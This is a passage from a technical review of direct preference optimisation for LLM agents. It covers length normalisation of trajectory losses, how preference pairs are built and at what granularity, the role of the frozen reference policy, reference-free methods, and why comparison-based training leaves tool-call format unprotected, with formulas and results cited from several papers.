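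The normalisation does not, in fact, make trajectories count equally. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the weights $\phi$ add up to about 1.5 for two actions and 7.2 for twenty. The longer trajectory still has almost five times the total weight, compared with ten times under the plain loss. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, ran into this with assistants that must ask for missing information before they call a tool. In those pairs the preferred dialogue is longer, with 4.1 turns on average against 2.8. In pairs where the assistant should refuse because no tool fits, it is shorter, with 1.0 turn against 2.3. They conclude that the number of turns alone biases the comparison, in opposite directions for the two skills, so they divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its trajectory. (Their printed version of $\phi$ lacks the factor $\gamma^t$.)

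When weights depend on trajectory length, actions that both trajectories share may no longer cancel in the loss. Suppose that the preferred trajectory has two actions, the rejected one has twenty, and both take the same second action in the same state. Under the plain loss, this action cancels. Under DMPO with $\gamma = 0.9$, it has weight 0.47 on the preferred side and 0.89 on the rejected side, so training lowers its probability although it was part of the better attempt. Dividing by the sum of the weights does not restore the cancellation for the second action, and it removes the cancellation for the first, which DMPO weights equally on both sides.

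Studies of single responses also give little evidence that normalisation helps in general. Shi and colleagues present their derivation as the missing explanation for why dividing by length works in *SimPO* (2024), a preference method without a reference policy. But an appendix to *SimPO* reports that dividing DPO's log-ratios by the number of tokens did not help consistently, and that the only significant gain came with a model whose preference data had a strong length bias. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that a similar division clearly lowered the scores of its own DPO variant on two chat benchmarks, and attributes this to optimising the average reward per token instead of the total. In these cases the outputs share a prompt, so there is no constant to remove, and normalisation seems to help when it offsets a bias in the data.

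Unequal lengths can still make training collapse. Ma and colleagues trained on segments cut from dialogues, without normalisation, and varied the number of turns on each side. Three turns on both sides gave a goal score of 8.40. One rejected turn and three preferred turns gave 7.77, slightly below imitation alone. With three rejected turns and one preferred, or five rejected and three preferred, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a normal conversation. They attribute this to the constant that fails to cancel, but a constant only shifts the margin, which changes the size of an update and not its direction. A more likely cause is that the rejected side is longer, so training lowers the probability of more text than it raises. A difference in length is not enough by itself to cause collapse, since complete continuations of unequal length, taken from the point of the error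 to the end of each dialogue, trained without collapse and scored 8.19.

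## Which trajectories are compared, and at what grain

The derivation of the trajectory loss assumes the preference pairs already exist. In practice, researchers have to build them by choosing where the attempts come from, which attempt counts as better, and how much of each to compare, from a whole trajectory down to a single action. The model can learn from the loss only the differences that the pairs contain.

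### The early recipe

ETO, the baseline in Shi and colleagues' tests of DMPO, set the pattern for much of the later work. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) first train a model to imitate expert trajectories. The agent then attempts every training task once. For each task, the researchers compare the final rewards of the agent's and the expert's trajectories, mark the trajectory with the higher reward as preferred, and drop the pair if the rewards are equal. They train on these pairs with the plain trajectory loss, then use the improved agent to collect new failures.

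The table gives average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 100, for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The middle column is a control in which the agent imitates its own successful attempts as well as the expert's.

| Test set | Imitation | Imitation with own successes | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
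| ALFWorld, seen | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

The model is old and its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but learning from failures clearly helped more than imitating additional successes, especially on unfamiliar science tasks. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two rounds and began to decline after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

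The researchers also tried leaving out the imitation stage. The untrained model scored 17.9 on WebShop. Training it on pairs of its own better and worse attempts at each task lowered the score to 12.5. Training it to imitate only its successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, and ETO after that raised it to 51.2. So the model could already solve some of the tasks, and imitation made it do so far more reliably, while comparison alone did not. The scores don't measure how much of this difference was due to format.

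### One label for many actions

In a comparison of whole trajectories, one label covers every action. Suppose an agent looking for Yusuf Rossi's order calls `get_product`, reads the error, calls `get_order`, and then tells him the wrong delivery date. The second call is the right response to the error, but the loss lowers its probability along with those of the two mistakes. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

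When both trajectories take the same action in the same state, the actions cancel, which protects some correct steps. This protection is limited because an action includes the agent's reasoning. If one attempt begins with "I need his account first" and the other with "Let me look up the customer", the two lookups make the same call but don't cancel exactly because their texts differ.

If a task requires ten independent decisions to all be right, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts. A failed attempt contains on average 8.5 right decisions and 1.5 wrong ones, and the loss pushes down the probability of all ten. The agent can still learn from these pairs, because the right choice at any given decision occurs in every successful attempt but in only 85% of failed ones. Over many pairs the updates favour the right choice, but most of the upward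 and downward pushes cancel out, so the agent needs a lot of pairs to learn.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the agent as if it had gone wrong from its first action, although the real mistake may come much later. They also tested a version that compares single actions. The agent followed the expert's trajectory up to some step, then chose the next action itself and finished the task. The preferred action for that step came from whichever run, the expert's or the agent's, ended with the higher reward.

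On WebShop, the same settings as before reduced the score from 63.1 after imitation to 8.3, which is lower than before any training. A learning rate ten times smaller and a larger $\beta$ prevented the collapse but gave 62.8, no improvement on imitation. Mixing both kinds of pair gave 64.3, compared with 67.4 for whole trajectories. The researchers suspect inaccurate labels. For example, if the agent correctly calls `get_order` and later misreports the date, the expert's run gets the higher reward, so the agent's correct call becomes the rejected action.

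### Groups of actions

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* combines three grains of comparison in a method called Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL). It builds trajectory pairs as ETO does. For step pairs, the agent takes over from the expert at each step and completes the task, and the loss compares the agent's whole continuation with the expert's. This avoids blaming a single action for everything that follows.

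The third kind of pair compares groups of consecutive actions, such as walking to a fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. GPT-4o, or a simpler rule, cuts the expert's trajectory into groups. The agent then generates its own group with the same number of actions from the same starting point. The researchers estimate a group's reward by having the agent finish the task five times from where the group ends and averaging the outcomes. The final loss is the sum of the three DPO losses and an imitation term.

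With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over household tasks, shopping and database queries was 60.9 after imitation, 63.5 with ETO, 63.8 with a step-level method called IPR, and 67.3 with HPL. ETO and IPR differ by less than the variation between random seeds, so neither whole-trajectory nor step-level comparison has an advantage here. Removing the group comparison from HPL lowered its score more than removing either of its other two comparisons.

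But these results don't isolate the effect of grain. HPL also orders its group pairs, starting with short groups that differ clearly in reward. Without this ordering, its score in a separate test fell from 67.8 to 65.3, so roughly half of its lead over ETO may come from the order of the data. Its loss also includes an imitation term, which the published version of ETO lacks.

The groups have weaker support from theory than from experiments. A proposition in the paper gives a group length at which the loss has low variance and almost no extra bias. This length grows quickly as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the setting the paper considers suitable for its benchmarks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.1$, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives 528 actions, whereas the fixed-size groups in the experiments had three.

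### Two actions after the same history

A same-state pair contains two alternative actions after an identical history, so any difference in their labels must come from the actions or what follows them. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between such pairs and whole trajectories.

Their agent plans household tasks in a simulator and has to avoid creating hazards. For example, it should switch off an electric fan before wiping it with a wet towel. The agent is a 32-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and its instructions require each action to be a JSON object with one field for the command and one for the reasoning. When an automatic check detects a hazard, GPT-4o writes short feedback and, where necessary, identifies the step responsible. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent chooses again after reading the feedback.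 The researchers then delete the feedback so that the unsafe and safe actions follow the same text.

The alternatives in their experiment were two kinds of trajectory DPO that used an equal amount of data. One paired safe runs with unsafe runs, and the other also required both runs to complete the task, so that they differed in safety but not in success. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed safely. The last two columns use variants of the benchmark with an extra object in the room or a different object to handle.

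| Training | 32 evaluation tasks | 147 tasks with an extra object | 138 tasks with a changed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 0.219 | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| Trajectory DPO | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Trajectory DPO, both runs successful | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| DPO on same-state pairs, after imitation | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.469 |

Both forms of trajectory DPO stayed close to the untrained model. In one task the agent had to put a peach on a dirty plate, and after trajectory DPO it skipped cleaning the plate. Safe and unsafe runs differ in dozens of ways unrelated to safety, and the loss spreads its updates over all of them.

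The advantage of same-state pairs over imitation is much smaller, at about two tasks in the first column, one in the second and five in the third. Lee and colleagues trained with a single random seed and chose the best checkpoint on the same 32 tasks they report, where one task changes the score by 0.031. The experiment is therefore good evidence against whole trajectories in this setting, but only weak evidence that the comparison adds much to imitating the safe action.

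They also trained on the same-state pairs without the imitation stage. The agent then completed 8 of the 32 tasks safely (0.250), one fewer than with imitation, but its overall success rate was higher, at 0.656 against 0.594. It took 90 training steps to reach its best checkpoint instead of 30. Its overall success rate was still 0.594 after 210 steps, whereas the version that began with imitation had dropped to about 0.31 by step 150. Imitation made training faster but was not essential. One reason may be that the untrained model already completed 65.6% of the tasks, which required it to write readable actions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that have yet to learn the format.

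A second experiment, with a smaller model, supports the case for same-state pairs. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate successful runs, then trained it further on text versions of two games. In BabyAI the agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, and in BabaIsAI it can change the rules of a puzzle. DPO on branches from a shared state gave success rates 8 and 16 percentage points higher than DPO on separately sampled runs.

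Where the comparisons fall in a trajectory may explain part of the gain. With separate runs, 79.3% of the comparisons fell within the first fifth of the trajectory, probably because two runs soon reach different states. An agent trained on separate runs therefore sees few comparisons that show how to finish a task. When the researchers restored saved states along a successful run and branched from there, 56.4% of the comparisons fell in its second half.

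### When the environment cannot be rewound

Most real websites and customers cannot be returned to an earlier state, so some researchers compare steps that only roughly correspond. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, match steps by position. Their agent handles requests for prior authorisation, which is an insurer's advance approval of a medical procedure. It selects passages from coverage rules until it chooses to stop, and a fixed program then decides the request from those passages alone.

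The training runs had 3 to 8 steps, while test runs could have up to 20. The researchers state that DPO on whole trajectories could not extrapolate to runs longer than those in training, but they give no figures. They then paired the first action of a better run with the first action of a worse one, the second with the second, and so on. This version made the right decision in 92.0% of cases, after 10.6 steps on average. Imitation reached the same accuracy but always used all 20 steps. The best fixed rule, which read five passages, reached 62.0%.

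Pairing by position doesn't solve the credit problem, because every action is still judged by the outcome of its run. At the start of training all margins are zero, so the two losses push the paired actions in the same direction. However, the stepwise version ignores the extra actions of the longer run, and later in training each step gets its own factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$. Either difference could help with unequal lengths. The agent is a small network with eleven possible actions, all of which the program can read, so the study provides no evidence about format.

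*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* pairs steps by similarity instead. For each step of the preferred trajectory, an algorithm finds the most similar step in the rejected one, without moving backwards through the rejected trajectory. The similarity score depends on whether the two steps have the same action and tool, and on how many words their stored notes share. The algorithm therefore favours pairs in which both runs did the same thing, and the model can learn the least from these pairs about what to do.

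### The case for whole trajectories

Whole trajectories take little work to label. ETO needs one attempt per training task and the final reward. Lee and colleagues used about 64 GPU-hours and 1,875 calls to GPT-4o to collect and filter 633 pairs, and trained on 475 of them. They also needed a simulator that can restore an exact state and check for hazards automatically.

The label of a whole trajectory also records an observed outcome, while the label of a step is usually an estimate. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. If the agent runs the task to the end once after each action, the outcomes differ in half of the cases, and in 40% of those the worse action succeeds and the better one fails. With five runs per action, the estimated difference in success rate still has a standard error of about 0.31, while the true difference is 0.1. *Solving the Granularity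 Mismatch* gives this noise as a reason to keep the trajectory loss alongside finer-grained ones.

Some faults only appear over several steps. Turning on a tap and declaring the task finished are each harmless, but doing both without turning the tap off leaves a hazard. In Lee and colleagues' data, 390 of 743 candidate pairs required information from an earlier action or state to explain why the chosen action was unsafe. After the simulator returned to the selected step, the agent avoided the hazard in 255 of those 390 cases. Finding the step at fault is therefore difficult, even with a strong model's help.

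Another way to improve the signal is to keep whole trajectories but choose more informative failures. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) trains a second agent to produce them. This agent learns to prefer the higher-reward run in each pair of failed runs, so its own runs tend to come close to success. The main agent then learns from both agents' failures, paired with expert runs and with each other.

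With Llama-2 7B, this raised the WebShop score from 63.0 with ETO to 66.7, and the score on unseen ScienceWorld tasks from 55.5 to 62.0. The imitation term in the loss, which has a weight of 0.1, seems unlikely to have caused the gain, since a weight of 0.01 gave a WebShop score at least as high. Replacing the failing agent with a second ordinary agent gave only 62.8, so the kind of failure appears to matter more than the number of failures.

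### Malformed output on the rejected side

How researchers collect and filter failures also determines whether the pairs contain malformed output. ETO keeps the agent's failed attempts whole. In ALFWorld, an invalid action returns "Nothing happened" and the run continues, so the invalid action stays in the record. The rejected trajectories can therefore contain any format errors the agent still makes after imitation, and a single label covers those errors, its other mistakes and its correct actions.

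One near miss that Jung, Padhi and colleagues describe combines the two problems. In a ScienceWorld task, the agent dug up soil, filled the pots, planted the seeds and grew a lemon, but then failed because of "action-format errors" in its last command. If this run is the rejected half of a pair, training lowers the probability of both the faulty command and the correct steps before it. Its reward was 0.50, so it would be preferred over a lower-scoring run, and training would then make the faulty command more likely.

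Same-state methods tend to exclude malformed output. Ko and colleagues have a much larger model write the alternatives, and keep one only if it is valid and its parsed action differs from the original. *SafeBranch* checks what a proposed action would do, which requires an action the program can interpret, and its filter requires the preferred action to be executable. The mistaken `get_product` call in Chen and Yuille's *Agentic-DPO* also has valid JSON, and only the choice of tool is wrong.

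The main advantage of such pairs is that they isolate the decision, but they contain no malformed outputs for training to discourage. The model has to learn the format from earlier training or from another part of the loss. Adding malformed outputs to the rejected side supplies those examples, but it can also reduce what the model learns about the decision. If every rejected action lacked a closing bracket, training could widen the margin by making missing brackets less likely, and the model might learn very little about which tool to call.

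## What the frozen reference policy does and does not do

Where the format has to come from earlier training, the reference policy is the only trace of that training in the DPO loss. The loss that engineers compute protects the format much less than the ideal objective from which DPO is derived. That objective penalises departures from the reference, such as starting to drop closing brackets.

### Zero point, weight and optimum

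The reference sets the zero point of every log-ratio, so when training starts from a copy of it, the loss depends only on how the model's probabilities have changed since then. The margin can therefore be positive while the worse output is still more likely. In the earlier two-action example, the reference makes the wrong call with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. If training moves these to 0.55 and 0.45, the margin is positive, but the wrong call is still more likely.

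After DPO training, the preferred output often has a higher log-ratio to the reference than the rejected output but not a higher probability. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a Mistral chat model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on held-out pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred output had the higher log-ratio in 71.8% of pairs but the higher probability in only 49.5%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that DPO measures from the reference because the loss could otherwise give credit for preferences that the starting model already had.

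The reference also affects how strongly each pair counts. Write $\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the trained policy and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference. The margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, and the factor in front of each pair's update is

$$\sigma(-m_\theta) = \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)\big).$$

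The reference's log-probabilities are constants, so they have no gradient and affect the update only through the weight on each pair. This weight lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a pair's update but never reverse it. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference a "data weight adjuster". Because all tokens in a pair share the same weight, the reference cannot specifically protect the format tokens.

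With a small $\beta$, the weight shrinks slowly. It falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when $e^{m_\theta} = 9$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ requires the odds of the preferred output against the rejected one to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Over a trajectory of a thousand tokens, that is a small average change per token, but the loss does not spread the change evenly across tokens.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, have the opposite worry, that the weight can shrink too early. If $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$, the weight has dropped to 0.12, although the model still gives the rejected output 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. They call this premature satisfaction. To prevent it, they replace $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative. With otherwise identical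 settings, the preferred output was then more probable than the rejected one in 60.4% of held-out pairs, up from 55.9%.

Whether the satisfaction is premature depends on the aim. A preference label means only that one trajectory has a higher reward, and under the KL-penalised objective a small reward advantage need not overturn a strong tendency of the reference policy. But when a tool call returns an error, an engineer surely wants the right call to become more likely than the failing one. The size of the problem also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same log-probabilities give a weight of 0.45, so the effect requires larger log-probability differences, which long trajectories can easily produce.

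Finally, the reference and $\beta$ together define the ideal optimum, in which each output has its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. For two outputs this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

The reference policy sets the starting probability of each output, and the reward scales it up or down. If the reference policy gives an output zero probability, no reward can raise it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the reward implied by a DPO model is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small. A format the model has not yet learned falls in this range.

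Liu and colleagues varied $\beta$ for two chat models. The scores are length-corrected win rates, in per cent, against GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B: score | Tülu 2 7B: score | Mistral: preferred output more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
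| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% |

Loosening the penalty improves results up to a point, after which they suddenly get worse. At the smallest penalty value, the Mistral model ranked the pairs best but wrote its worst answers, and the Tülu model broke down.

Of the common tokens whose probability changed most in this experiment, the end-of-sequence marker lost the most, and it lost more at smaller $\beta$, so the outputs grew longer. This drop may simply reflect a preference for long answers in the data. But the end marker is a format token, and Liu and colleagues conclude that penalising whole sequences does not effectively prevent extreme changes at single tokens.

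### Freezing and refreshing the reference

A log-ratio can serve as a reward only if the policy in its denominator stays fixed. If the reference were updated to match the model at every step, every margin would stay at zero and every weight at one half, and nothing would restrain the training.

Because the reference is frozen, engineers can also compute its log-probabilities in advance. The open-source training program documented in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers this as an option. The plain trajectory loss needs only one stored number per trajectory, the sum of the reference's log-probabilities over the agent's own tokens. By default, the program uses the model as it was before preference training as the reference and sets $\beta$ to 0.1.

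The same program can refresh the reference during training. By default, it replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. This option can't be used with stored log-probabilities, because they would go out of date. The option comes from a method called TR-DPO. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, TR-DPO beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points.

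Updating the reference policy between rounds is also common. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a standard loop in which the model from one round becomes the reference for the next and helps generate new pairs. They recommend this loop because the new pairs can cover better outputs than the original data did.

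Refreshing loosens the penalty, however. If each round reached its ideal optimum for the same reward, the first would give $\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the second would multiply by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $k$ rounds the policy would be

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{k r/\beta}.$$

Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ thus end where one round at about 0.033 would. Damage to the format also becomes part of the new baseline. If the first round lowers the share of valid actions from 99% to 95%, the second round penalises departures from the 95% policy, so even a perfectly enforced penalty would not return the model to 99%.

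The reference need not be an earlier copy of the model. Pan and colleagues train a model once, then train the original model again from the start with the trained one as the reference. Pairs that the first run learned well get more weight from the beginning of the second run. This raised scores on two chat benchmarks by about 2.5 points on average.

Some stronger models can also serve as the reference, but others make the result worse. In Liu and colleagues' tests, using a better Mistral model as the reference raised the Mistral score from 16.25 to 20.25, while using a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters lowered it to 15.37. With the better Mistral model as its reference, Tülu 2 scored 7.85, below its score before training. Liu and colleagues suspect that a reference has to resemble the model being trained. *sDPO: Don't Use Your Data All at Once* (2024), which describes a different method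 from the SDPO of Ma and colleagues, likewise found that an already aligned 7-billion-parameter reference gave a better result than a far more capable one with 70 billion.

### A reference from before or after imitation

The reference is usually the model from the imitation stage. Where no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues create one by training on the preferred outputs. For an agent, the reference determines how likely correctly formatted output is at the start of training. A base model that has not been trained on the harness's tags might write a valid action in 1 of 100 attempts, and after imitation it might do so in 99. With the base model as the reference, valid output would need a large reward to become likely at the ideal optimum, whereas with the imitation-trained model it would need none.

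Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, report a similar difference between imitation and reward-based training inside the network. They tracked the internal activity associated with two faults, repeating text and agreeing too readily with the user. Imitation substantially changed the set of internal directions that supported each fault, while reward-based training mostly kept those directions and changed how often, or how strongly, the model used them. Formats could plausibly behave the same way, but the study did not test them.

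The choice of reference also affects the training logs, which record the implicit reward ($\beta$ times the log-ratio) for both outputs in each pair. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tracked this reward in their summarisation model. When imitation came first, the reward fell even for preferred summaries, but it also fell for rejected ones, and the margin between them grew. Without prior imitation, the average reward showed little trend, and the reward for preferred summaries stayed above zero.

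Their explanation is an identity. If one averages the implicit reward over outputs that the reference itself would write, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The average implicit reward over the reference's own outputs is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policies differ. In the two-action example with $\beta = 1$, the optimum gives the right call an implicit reward of 0.48 and the wrong call −0.52. The reference makes the right call 40% of the time and the wrong call 60%, so the average is $0.4 \times 0.48 - 0.6 \times 0.52 \approx -0.12$. If imitation has fitted the reference to the preferred outputs, those outputs are typical of the reference, and their average implicit reward must fall too. If the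 reference is a base model that has not been fitted to them, their average implicit reward can rise.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object to the assumption that the reference generates outputs like the preferred ones. They argue that it is more realistic to assume it generates both members of a pair. The identity then requires only that the average over both sides falls, so the preferred side may rise, as the right call does in the example. The objection is fair for pairs sampled from the reference, but weaker for agents trained by imitation on expert trajectories that are later reused as the preferred side, as in ETO.

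The implicit reward may fall because the output format is damaged, or because the preferred action has lost probability to a version that paraphrases its reasoning and keeps every tag. The logged reward doesn't distinguish the two cases because it is a sum over all tokens.

### Training without a reference

Some methods drop the reference altogether. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead of the log-ratio and demands a fixed lead $\delta$:

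$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \delta\right)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. ORPO, another method from 2024, combines a comparison without a reference with an imitation loss on the preferred output.

The simplest version replaces the log-ratios with plain log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues worked out that this corresponds to maximising the reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are. The ideal optimum is then proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ alone, as if the reference gave every possible text the same probability. Almost every possible text is gibberish, and at this optimum a valid action would be more likely than any given piece of gibberish only if its reward were higher.

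Models trained this way still write sensible text because they start from the weights of a trained model, and a short run at a low learning rate changes those weights little. These same conditions probably provide much of the protection that people credit to the reference term in DPO.

The evidence on how dropping the reference affects performance is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Mistral, the plain loss without a reference scored 12.84 with answers averaging 745 tokens, while DPO with its best $\beta$ scored 16.25 with answers averaging 359. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. But Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.3 to 6.4 points in all four settings. SimPO also normalises for length and adds the fixed lead, so its advantage may not come from dropping the reference. Pan and colleagues describe SimPO as less robust and more prone to forgetting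 earlier abilities. All of these results are for chat, and none include a count of parse failures.

### What the recorded pairs leave open

The KL penalty in the original objective is an average over the current policy's outputs. If the model began to produce malformed actions that the reference rarely produces, the penalty would rise. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs without generating any outputs, and its loss uses only the probabilities of the recorded outputs.

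Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Their counterexample has three possible outputs, and the reference policy assigns probability only to the first two. A policy can have almost the right log-ratios on those two and still put a little probability on the third. Its KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, but the problem can't be detected from the data.

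They also measured the divergence in models that summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. After DPO it was 44.9 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69.0 for one with 2.8 billion, or roughly one unit per token. They then added an explicit penalty, estimated from outputs that the model wrote during training, which needs no new preference labels. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the model's own unlabelled outputs in the same way. With the added penalty, the divergence fell to 27.1 and 49.0, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the baseline rose by 4 and 6 percentage points. The extra penalty should have had little effect if DPO's built-in penalty already worked everywhere.

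Kim and colleagues describe exactly what the loss leaves undetermined. Starting from any policy that minimises the loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all recorded outputs for a given prompt by the same factor and distribute the remaining probability over other texts in any way. The new policy also minimises the loss, because the factor adds the same amount to both log-ratios in every pair and cancels. The same cancellation removes $Z(x)$, which is what made DPO possible.

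Now apply this to a format that the model has not learned. Suppose that the reference writes valid actions 1% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$. For simplicity, let all valid actions have one reward and all invalid actions another. To reach 99% valid actions at the ideal optimum, the odds must go from 1/99 to 99, a factor of $99^2 = 9801$. By the formula for the odds, the reward gap between valid and invalid actions has to be

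$$\beta \log 9801 = 0.1 \times 9.19 \approx 0.92.$$

The required gap of 0.92 is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it means a judge would prefer the valid action in only about 72% of comparisons. A reward of 1 for a readable action and 0 for an unreadable one would exceed it.

But the gap between valid and invalid actions has to come from the data. If both actions in every pair are valid, the value of validity cancels out of each comparison, so the pairs are equally consistent with a gap of 0.92, zero, or −5.

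Suppose the reference policy's 1% of valid actions consists of 0.4% right calls and 0.6% wrong calls, and the right call has a reward 0.1 higher than the wrong one. At $\beta = 0.1$, this difference multiplies the odds of the right call over the wrong one by $e$. All three policies below have the correct margin of 0.1, so they have the same loss.

| Policy | Right call | Wrong call | Invalid action |
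|---|---|---|---|
| Format still unlearned | 0.64% | 0.36% | 99% |
| Format learned | 63.8% | 35.2% | 1% |
| Format worse than before | 0.064% | 0.036% | 99.9% |

Using the policy trained by imitation as the reference improves the ideal optimum, but it does not prevent DPO from making valid actions less likely. If the reference writes valid actions 99% of the time and the trained policy drops to 50%, the original objective would impose a penalty of about 0.16, while the DPO loss on pairs of valid trajectories can stay the same.

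A training run's starting point and the way the network generalises from the recorded outputs to others determine which of these policies the run approaches. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected outputs gradually declined, so some probability was moving to texts outside the pairs. This can be good, as in an example from Song, Swamy and colleagues where DPO finds the best output even though it is missing from the data.

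In a version of that example, three outputs start at probability 1/3 each, and the model represents the second as lying halfway between the other two. The pairs favour the second output over the first. Training can widen the margin between them only by moving along the line from the first output towards the third. After one such step the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the preferred output has lost probability and the third output, which appears in no pair, has gained it. This is good extrapolation if the third output is an excellent answer, but the same shift happens if it is a tool call without a closing bracket.

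## Why comparison alone leaves the format unprotected

For pairs of well-formed trajectories, the DPO loss can be equally low whether the model writes valid actions 99% or 1% of the time. The value of the loss therefore does not determine what happens to the format, which depends on the individual updates and on how an update to one token affects the others.

### The gradient, one token at a time

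A trajectory's log-probability is a sum over the tokens that the agent wrote. Let $v_k$ be the $k$-th of these tokens and $c_k$ all the text before it. For one pair, the gradient of the trajectory loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\left[\sum_{k \in \tau_w}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v_k \mid c_k) - \sum_{k \in \tau_l}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v_k \mid c_k)\right].$$

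Training moves the weights against this gradient, pushing up the probability of every token in the preferred trajectory and pushing down the probability of every token in the rejected one, including tags and braces. The same factor scales every token's contribution.

The gradients still differ in size from token to token. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability is $1-p$ with respect to its own logit and $-q$ with respect to the logit of any other token with probability $q$. The absolute values add up to $2(1-p)$, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO*. The total is 0.02 for a brace with probability 0.99 and 1.2 for a tool name with probability 0.4. *ConfPO* (2025) found similarly uneven gradients in a model with 8 billion parameters,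 where a few tokens had much larger gradients than the rest.

A well-learned format therefore gets only a small direct push either way. The push weakens as a token in the preferred trajectory becomes more likely, but strengthens as a token in the rejected trajectory becomes less likely. A rejected brace whose probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.5 gets a downward push fifty times as large. Within the loss, only the factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ limits this growth.

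The table shows the gradient applied to the second action in the search for Yusuf Rossi's order, assuming both attempts begin that action with the same reasoning.

| Part of the action | Preferred | Rejected | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tag, first brace, `name` field | same text | same text, same history | none |
| Tool name | `get_order` | `get_product` | up for the first, down for the second |
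| Remaining JSON, closing tag, end marker | same text | same text, different history | up after `get_order`, down after `get_product` |

### Tokens before the first difference

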